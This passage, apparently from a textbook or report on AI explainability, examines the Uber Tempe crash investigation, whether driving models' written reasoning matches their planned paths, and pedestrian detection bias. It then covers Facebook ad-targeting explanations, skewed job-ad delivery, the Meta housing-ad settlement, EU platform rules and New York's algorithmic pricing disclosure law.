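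Two simulations support this. Uber reran the scene with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history after reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing mid-block. This software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its standard emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

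### From the software to the company

The NTSB couldn't tell from the driving logs why the operator didn't intervene, so it used video from inside the car and phone records. The operator said she had been looking at the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction, and a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause.

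The NTSB also found that Uber had made such distraction more likely. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash. It had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

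These findings about Uber came mostly from interviews, company records and the absence of documents that should have existed. Explaining the software would have revealed few of these findings, as in the Dutch case about drivers' accounts.

Detailed evidence of an organisation's failures doesn't guarantee that it will answer for them. The NTSB can't impose consequences in Bovens's sense. It makes recommendations but doesn't assign blame, and US law bars people from using its reports in lawsuits for damages, so other bodies had to act on the evidence. Arizona suspended Uber's testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

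### What cars must record and companies must report

The NTSB could write its timeline only because Uber's test car had stored so much data. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues point out in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) that an investigator needs a detailed record of all aspects of a car's decisions, while a driver supervising the same car may need to know only that it hasn't recognised a cyclist.

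On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Vehicles must store safety-relevant data for oversight, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits of how a manufacturer manages safety and on its "safety case", a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

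How much data to store is disputed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a working group agreed on a proposal to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, that would have covered the whole period from the first detection to the crash. But images alone wouldn't have shown that the software kept changing its classification of what it had detected, which was the most useful fact in the logs. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), published by CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, warns that storing non-essential data would raise costs and overcomplicate vehicles. The Tempe crash suggests that object classifications and predicted paths are essential, and they take up far less space than video.

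In the United States, companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under an order first issued in 2021. The current version, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit, or an automated vehicle had to be towed. Many lesser crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated vehicles, and publishes the data after removing personal and confidential business information.

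These reports are meant to help NHTSA decide which crashes to investigate, so they contain much less information than an investigation would. Companies don't have to report near misses. NHTSA also declined to require independent verification, arguing that verification would delay the reports and that the agency can investigate further when necessary.

### Attention maps, replays and written reasons

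Engineers need explanations before a crash as well as after one. In early work, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer from camera images and produce an attention map, which highlights the parts of the image it gives most weight. Because a highlighted region may not affect the steering, they also hid regions one at a time and kept only those that changed the output. This step guards against false alarms like those heatmaps gave for hospital tags.

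Replaying a recorded scene is often more informative, because engineers can change one thing and see what the car does. Uber's simulation was an explanation of this kind, comparing what happened with what would have happened under different software. A replay is less reliable when the change would have affected other people's behaviour, since the recording can't show how they would have reacted.

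*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that explains a car's actions in writing. Annotators watched about 77 hours of dashcam video and described what the car was doing and why, for example that it was slowing down because the light was red. The researchers trained one network to control the car and another to write such sentences, and they trained the second to attend to the same parts of the image as the first. This makes it more likely that a sentence mentions something the controller responded to, but not that it gives the right reason. The annotators had only watched the video and were guessing at the drivers' reasons, so the network learned to write explanations that sound plausible.

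### Do the words match the driving?

Newer driving models generate a written rationale before they choose a path. They are called vision-language-action models because a single system processes images, produces text and plans the driving. If the path depended on the text, the text would explain the decision much better than a sentence generated alongside it. But *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models derive both the text and the path from the same visual information, so the text may not influence the path at all.

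Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models in which the text does feed into the planning. They kept the scene the same and edited the model's own reasoning, for instance by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Since a model may react to any change of wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

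$$\text{effect of meaning} = D(\text{edited}, \text{original}) - D(\text{paraphrased}, \text{original})$$

D is the average distance in metres between the two paths the model plans. The researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The first two columns of results below give each effect as a percentage of that movement, calculated from their figures.

| Model and test scenes | Rewriting the decision | Deleting the text | Path ended on the side the text named |
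|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −1% | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched the direction given in its text, but reversing the text changed the path less than deleting it did. Its reasoning therefore describes the car's direction fairly accurately but has only a weak effect on it. Alpamayo-1.5's text had more influence on the path than any other model's, but when the text named a side, the path ended on that side less than half the time. AutoVLA's reasoning would be more useful to a passenger who wants to know where the car is going, while Alpamayo-1.5's would be more useful to an engineer who wants to correct the driving by correcting the reasoning.

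Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. That is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but blanking every camera is such a drastic change that almost any other effect looks small in comparison. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by about 2 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. The direction test is also rough, because a car that nudges left on a road curving right may still end up further right. Even so, the text predicted the direction no better than chance, which makes it a poor explanation.

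The researchers also digitally removed the object a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text consistently stopped citing the object, but the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models understand what makes a car act, using 7,285 questions about real scenes. At a junction, for example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb may matter only if they step out, and a parked car may not matter at all. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing. It was a general-purpose model, and every driving model built on one of the general models tested scored lower than the model it was built on. Across all the models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with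 accuracy in planning a path (r = −0.1). Some of the lowest scores partly reflect formatting, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong.

Developers are trying to make a model's driving path match its stated reasoning more closely. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes training methods that reward a model when the two match, including one for Alpamayo-R1. The released version that Manalu and colleagues tested hadn't gone through reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers apply such rewards. Alpamayo-1.5 had gone through it and was more sensitive to its text, but its path matched the stated direction no more often. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for mismatches while the car is driving. This is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as yielding to a cyclist, while the path is a list of coordinates. Long reasoning is also too slow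 for real-time driving, so the most detailed explanations may never be available when the car has to act.

### Explaining the car to the people inside it

People inside a car mostly want to know what it is about to do and whether they need to worry. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo et al., 2015) reports a driving simulator study of 64 people in a car that could brake by itself. Messages that only described the action ("The car is braking") led to worse driving. Participants preferred messages that gave only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and drove better with them. Messages that gave both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

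*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du et al., 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. Explanations before the car acted were associated with more trust than explanations afterwards, but they made no difference to anxiety. Both experiments were small, and people in a simulator know they can't get hurt.

In a larger experiment, *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives with accurate or faulty explanations. Errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their opinion of its driving ability, although the driving was identical. People evidently judge how well a car drives partly by its explanations. That would often be a mistake with the models that Manalu and colleagues tested, and a car with fluent, sensible explanations could also seem safer than it is.

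Comfort is a real purpose of explanation, distinct from accountability, fairness, technical performance and societal impact by the test used earlier. A soothing message can comfort a passenger without helping an investigator, an engineer or anyone outside the car. Alpsancar and colleagues would place comfort among the social or economic purposes. But comfort is a poor aim by itself, because the message would work just as well if it were false. Trust is a better aim if it means trusting the car when it is reliable and doubting it when it isn't. An explanation that serves this aim must convey something true about how well the car drives, so it depends on the same evidence as technical performance.

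### Which pedestrians the car detects

Fairness in autonomous driving mostly concerns people outside the car. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well standard detection models found pedestrians with lighter and darker skin in images of US streets. Accuracy was about five percentage points lower on average for people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the difference.

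*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al., 2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Detection also differed significantly between men and women at night. An earlier version had reported a gap of 7.5 points between people with lighter and darker skin, but the later version presents age as the main problem, so the evidence is stronger for children than for skin colour.

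Both measures resemble the equal opportunity gap, but they cover people who are actually present instead of people who would graduate. Explanations might help engineers find the cause of such a gap. For example, children take up fewer pixels and may be rarer in the training data. A physical cause wouldn't make the gap acceptable, since a manufacturer can add sensors or program the car to drive more slowly near schools.

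These studies tested research models on single camera images, so they don't show how often commercial cars miss children. A car has many chances to detect the same person, and lidar and radar don't depend on skin colour. Misses in successive images aren't independent, though. If they were, a camera system that missed a child in 40% of images would miss the child in ten consecutive images only about once in 10,000 times. But Uber's system had more than five seconds of data on the woman in Tempe and never classified her as a pedestrian.

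### How the public can judge a fleet

People who share the road with driverless cars mainly need to know whether the cars hurt more or fewer people than human drivers do. They can't learn this from explanations of individual manoeuvres, because a company could explain every braking decision perfectly and still run a dangerous fleet. The earlier argument for testing systems rather than explaining them is stronger for driving than for lending, because crashes are easier to count than wrongly refused loans.

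Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This comparison is much more informative than any number of written rationales. However, the company chose the comparison, and human drivers don't report every minor crash, so independent researchers should check it.

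Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Suppose human drivers are involved in r deaths per mile, and a fleet drives n miles without any. If the fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of such a record would be about e^(−rn). To bring this below 5%, the fleet has to drive

$$n \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{r}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 deaths over the distance in Waymo's study, so the study provides little evidence about deaths. Companies also keep changing their software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

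The public can't calculate crash rates from the federal reports alone, because the reports list crashes but not the total miles each fleet has driven. NHTSA says the reports aren't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and argues that requiring mileage would change the programme's focus and add to the burden on companies. That burden seems small, since companies presumably already know how far their cars have driven. Without the mileage, people have to rely on whatever the companies choose to publish.

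Driverless cars can cause harms that crash rates don't measure. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions to driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. The head of the agency called this a "clear pattern", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A patient could die because a car delayed an ambulance without touching it, and the crash-reporting order wouldn't cover the incident. Cities could record how often driverless cars delay their emergency crews and for how long.

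Once the public or a regulator has found a pattern, someone still has to explain it. Explaining an error can be more widely useful when the driver is an automated system than when it is a person. The reason one person drives badly may apply only to them, but all of Uber's cars of the same model ran the same system. By explaining one crash in detail, investigators found a fault present in the whole fleet, and Uber could correct it in every car.

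## Consumer targeting in advertising and pricing

People whom an advertising system passes over usually don't know that there is anything to explain, because nobody tells them about the job or flat that it showed to others. Missing one advertisement matters much less than being refused a loan, but platforms such as Facebook show advertisements, including some for jobs, housing and credit, to billions of people a day.

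### How an advertisement reaches a person

Suppose a forestry company wants to advertise jobs on Facebook. It picks an audience, such as all adults living within 50 kilometres. It could narrow this to people with an interest that Facebook has inferred from their activity, or upload a list of its own contacts. Facebook then predicts how likely each person in the audience is to click. When one of them opens Facebook, the advertisement competes in an automatic auction with others aimed at the same person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

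$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, which here means clicking. In this invented example, the company bids €2 per click and competes with one other advertisement:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click | 1.6% | 1.4% |
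| Quality score | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total value of the job advertisement | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Total value of the rival advertisement | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Advertisement shown | Forestry job | Rival |

A small difference in the prediction determines who sees the job ad. Real auctions involve many rivals with different scores, so the split is rarely this complete.

If the man asks why he is seeing the advertisement, at least three answers are correct. The company wanted to reach adults living nearby. Facebook predicted he would click, based on what he and similar people had done before. The advertisement also narrowly beat its rival, and would have lost if the company had bid €1.80. Only the first answer was the company's own reason for showing him the advertisement. The company couldn't give him the other two because Facebook's owner, Meta, doesn't tell advertisers its predictions or the bids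 it makes for them.

Personalised pricing also involves several steps. A shop collects data about a customer. Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) lists location, income and shopping habits as examples. A model then predicts how likely the customer is to buy at each price, and a rule picks the price. Suppose a jacket costs the shop €40, and the model gives one customer a 50% chance of buying it at €60 and a 30% chance at €80. The expected profit is €10 at the lower price and €12 at the higher one, so the shop charges €80. Another customer, with chances of 60% and 20%, is offered the jacket for €60. A customer who asks "Why is my price €80?" could be asking about the data, the prediction, or the shop's decision to charge each person whatever earns it the most.

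### What Facebook told people in 2018

Facebook's advertisements have a "Why am I seeing this?" button. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) checked the button's explanations by becoming advertisers. They recruited 35 colleagues and relatives to install a browser extension, which recorded 26,173 advertisements and their explanations. They then ran 135 campaigns aimed at these people, 96 of which reached at least one of them, and compared each explanation with the audience they had chosen.

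Facebook's explanations never included more than one targeting attribute, even when the researchers had required two or three. In 23 campaigns that combined two attributes of the same type, Facebook always named the more common one. For example, when the researchers targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation included only video games.

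This explanation is a true counterfactual, since someone without an interest in video games would not have been in the audience. But it can omit the reason a viewer would care about. If a lender targeted people interested in both video games and debt relief, the viewer would probably learn only about video games. Andreou and colleagues warn that a malicious advertiser could disguise its targeting by adding a very common attribute, such as using Facebook on a mobile phone.

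When attributes were of different types, Facebook seemed to disclose demographic ones first, followed by interests, contact lists, and finally behaviours. The mobile phone trick could therefore hide only another behaviour, but an advertiser could hide almost anything behind a common demographic attribute. The order also matters because people often consider behaviours more sensitive than demographic facts, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

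Other information was missing or misleading. When an advertiser used data from a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal information), the explanation named the broker but not the attribute, such as income level. The researchers specified no location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might have wanted to reach people who lived where the viewer was. The small number of volunteers doesn't weaken these findings much, because a few counterexamples are enough to show that explanations can be incomplete. The rule for choosing which attribute to show is less certain, since the researchers inferred it from a limited set of combinations.

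### Later studies

Advertisers now leave more of the targeting to the platform. With Meta's Advantage+ Audiences, software looks for suitable people without the advertiser having to list interests. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 Facebook advertisements from 201 people. For local advertisements, such as those for nearby services, 67% of Meta's explanations of why a person saw the advertisement gave only generic information, like being over 18 and living in the United States. The researchers suspect Advantage+ is the reason but couldn't tell which advertisers had used it. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad*, Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024) used Australian data and also found that Meta's explanations don't always match how its system works.

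The broadest recent study, *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), analysed 48,511 explanations shown to people in Germany. The researchers called an explanation precise if it gave a specific value, such as an age range, and broad if it referred only to something like "your activity".

| | Facebook | Instagram | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise explanations | 99% | 99.6% | 77% | 1% |
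| Explanations about demographics, time or location | 89% | 65% | 69% | 78% |

Facebook's score and Castleman and Korolova's results seem contradictory because the two studies measured different things. "Aged 18 and older, in Germany" counts as precise in one study because it gives specific values, but it would be generic in the other because it doesn't distinguish the viewer from tens of millions of other people.

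Benzaamia and colleagues also tested whether YouTube's explanations were accurate. They set up four user profiles with different privacy settings and ran the same 60 searches on each. Eleven advertisements appeared for all four. For the profile that allowed personalisation and kept a search history, YouTube listed the search terms as a reason for showing the advertisements. For the others, it listed only the time of day and their general location, although the same searches had just been made. YouTube probably left the search terms out of those explanations, though the terms may have played no part for those profiles.

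Since 2018, Facebook's explanations have improved by separating the advertiser's choices from what Meta inferred. But they now show less about what the targeting was based on, because Meta has replaced some specific details with general topics, such as having interacted with advertisements about travel.

### Job advertisements that reach mostly men

The forestry company in the example chose an audience without regard to sex, but the auction still favoured the man. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found that this happens on Facebook. They advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so that each faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, the people shown the advertisements were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver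 jobs. The audience reached by some housing advertisements was over 72% Black, while for others it was about 51% Black.

One cause was Facebook's own prediction of who would be interested. The researchers made pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men or to women almost transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US adults, the audience was still about 60% men for the "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified the pictures and used that to decide who saw the advertisements.

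The budget also affected who saw an advertisement. The audience for an identical advertisement was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, probably because advertisers compete more for women's attention. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach fewer women without intending to. Ali and colleagues tested only their own advertisements, so they don't claim to show how skewed job advertisements are in general.

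No explanation given to a single viewer could have revealed any of this. A man who saw the advertisement for the lumber job could learn, correctly, that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in his area. A woman who didn't see it had no way to request an explanation and wouldn't have known about the job, whereas a refused borrower at least gets a letter. She could ask about the advertisements she did see, but those explanations wouldn't mention the job advertisement that lost the auction.

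The audience figures for one advertisement aren't enough to show bias in ad delivery. If 60% of viewers are men, that might be because more men were online that day. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, therefore say that auditors must compare pairs of advertisements. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from public voter records. They uploaded lists containing white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, then used each viewer's region as a sign of their race.

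### What the settlements changed

In 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from using age, gender or postcode to target advertisements for housing, jobs or credit. This restricted advertisers' choices but not Facebook's predictions. The US government sued over those in June 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms for housing advertisements relied partly on protected characteristics. Under the settlement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta built a Variance Reduction System. It checks who has seen a housing advertisement so far and adjusts the bids to bring the audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. The gap between the two is the variance:

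$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g \big|\,\text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g\,\big|$$

The sum runs over the groups g, such as men and women. If men account for half the eligible views but 90% of an advertisement's views, the variance is 40%. Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less by gender in 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and by race in 81%.

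Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements and declaring one in each pair to be about housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate each group's share of the eligible audience from the adjusted advertisements, which made the results for those advertisements look somewhat better than they should. Still, the system clearly made the audiences for golf and hair product advertisements more similar.

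The adjusted advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six pairs for a hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement, so the system made access more equal partly by reducing it for both. Meta also voluntarily applies the system to jobs and credit, but when the researchers declared the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, the variance stayed above 10%.

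The settlement's targets count views instead of people, so showing a job once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also give every advertisement equal weight, whatever its size. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views unadjusted. There is no evidence that Meta did this. Court oversight of the system was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

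European equality bodies have reached similar conclusions about job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The French rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination that October. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

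### EU rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires explanations for several audiences. Platforms must label advertisements, name the advertiser, and give each viewer "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see them. Platforms that use recommender systems, the software that selects and orders posts or videos, must set out the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. Platforms with over 45 million users in the EU must also offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling, so people can avoid profiling without having to understand how it works.

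The largest platforms must also keep each advertisement in a public archive for at least a year after it last ran, along with the groups it was meant to reach or exclude. This is potentially the most useful rule for accountability, because journalists and researchers can look up advertisements they never received. But Benzaamia and colleagues found serious faults in the archives. Meta's disclosed only age, gender and location. Google's gave categories without values, and X's listed words without the type of targeting they referred to. One person on X learned that an advertiser was targeting people interested in data centres, while the archive listed laptops and desktops.

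The archives also failed to show who was responsible for an advertisement's audience. Benzaamia and colleagues ran a YouTube campaign in which they chose only a country and let Google's software find the audience. Google's archive also listed demographic information and contextual signals as the advertiser's choices. If the software had skewed the audience, someone using the archive would have blamed the advertiser. Ali and colleagues' job advertisements would have looked neutral even in a perfect record of advertisers' choices, so an auditor also needs to know how many men and women each advertisement reached.

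The European Commission has started to enforce these rules. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's advertising archive was opaque and unreliable. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). On the same day the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show the full content of advertisements and update its archive faster. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for improvements, although a board of national regulators had judged it insufficient. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). None of these decisions concerned the explanations that individual viewers get.

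### Laws on personalised prices

Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since 10 November 2025, requires the exact words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" to appear clearly beside the price. *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Takes Effect* (2025) lists exemptions for insurers, many financial institutions, and offers to subscribers at less than their current price. Companies get a chance to correct each violation and may have to pay up to $1,000 for it if they don't, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

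Retailers challenged the law as a violation of free speech. A federal judge dismissed their case in October 2025, LexBlog reports, and they appealed. The state responded in February with the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026). According to Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026), the attorney general has also written to the grocery delivery company Instacart about reports that shoppers saw substantially different prices.

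The notice gives shoppers a fact they couldn't easily discover, but it explains little about the price. The customers who pay €80 and €60 for the same jacket would see the same words, and neither would learn which data the shop used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. A more useful notice would add a comparison, such as "most customers pay €65". Shops would resist this because it would encourage the customer paying €80 to look elsewhere. The prescribed wording does at least prevent shops from choosing a flattering reason.

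### When better predictions are the problem

A hospital and its patients both want an accurate model, but consumers may object to what makes a targeting model accurate. If men really are more likely to click on ads for forestry jobs, Facebook's prediction contains no technical error for a developer to fix, yet women still don't hear about the jobs. Similarly, a shop that improves its estimate of what each customer will pay can charge some of them more.

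In research that Castleman and Korolova cite, people with a history of disordered eating reported that targeted advertisements made their anxiety about food worse. Their past interest in dieting may make them likely to click on such ads. If the platform measures success in clicks, it has a reason to keep using that information even if the ads worsen their anxiety.

Accurate models are also hard to explain. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on an explanation system at Meta, report that the company's advertising models make "nonintuitive connections" between people's activity and advertisements. The explanation also had to appear within one or two seconds. A short, sensible explanation may therefore leave out much of what drove the prediction.

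### Do explanations protect consumers?

Explanations could protect people by showing them which settings to change. Castleman and Korolova tested one such setting, a Facebook option to "see less" of a topic. They asked a random half of their participants to use it for either parenting or body weight control, and measured the share of ads about that topic before and about two weeks later.

| | Before | After |
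|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "see less" | 16% | 14% |
| Parenting, did not | 13% | 19% |
| Body weight, used "see less" | 4% | 11% |
| Body weight, did not | 3% | 16% |

The researchers found no statistically significant effect and call the option ineffective, which is a little too strong. For both topics, people who used it saw a lower share than those who didn't, and each person contributed at most 22 advertisements, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the option clearly didn't stop the advertisements. Many participants had visited related websites at the researchers' request, which probably explains why the share for body weight rose even among those who had asked to see less. The explanations helped them little, because most of those attached to the remaining advertisements on these topics were generic. The experiment randomised the setting rather than the explanation,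 so it doesn't show how much a better explanation would help.

Other experiments tested whether explanations make targeting more acceptable. In studies published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2019, Kim, Barasz and John told some participants how an advertiser had used their data. The explanation made advertisements less effective when the data came from another website or when the company had inferred something the person hadn't stated. Advertisements became more effective when the explanation said the data came from the person's activity on the same site, provided the person trusted that site.

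These results give companies a reason to explain targeting selectively. A platform gains by telling people that it used a page they liked, but loses if it mentions an income estimate bought from a broker. Facebook's explanations in 2018 fitted this pattern, since they put demographic facts ahead of behaviour and never disclosed data supplied by brokers. Andreou and colleagues don't believe Facebook meant to mislead people, and it may have chosen common attributes because they were easy to understand. But a platform that gave only acceptable reasons would leave out those most likely to put people off, which would also best help them decide whether to object.
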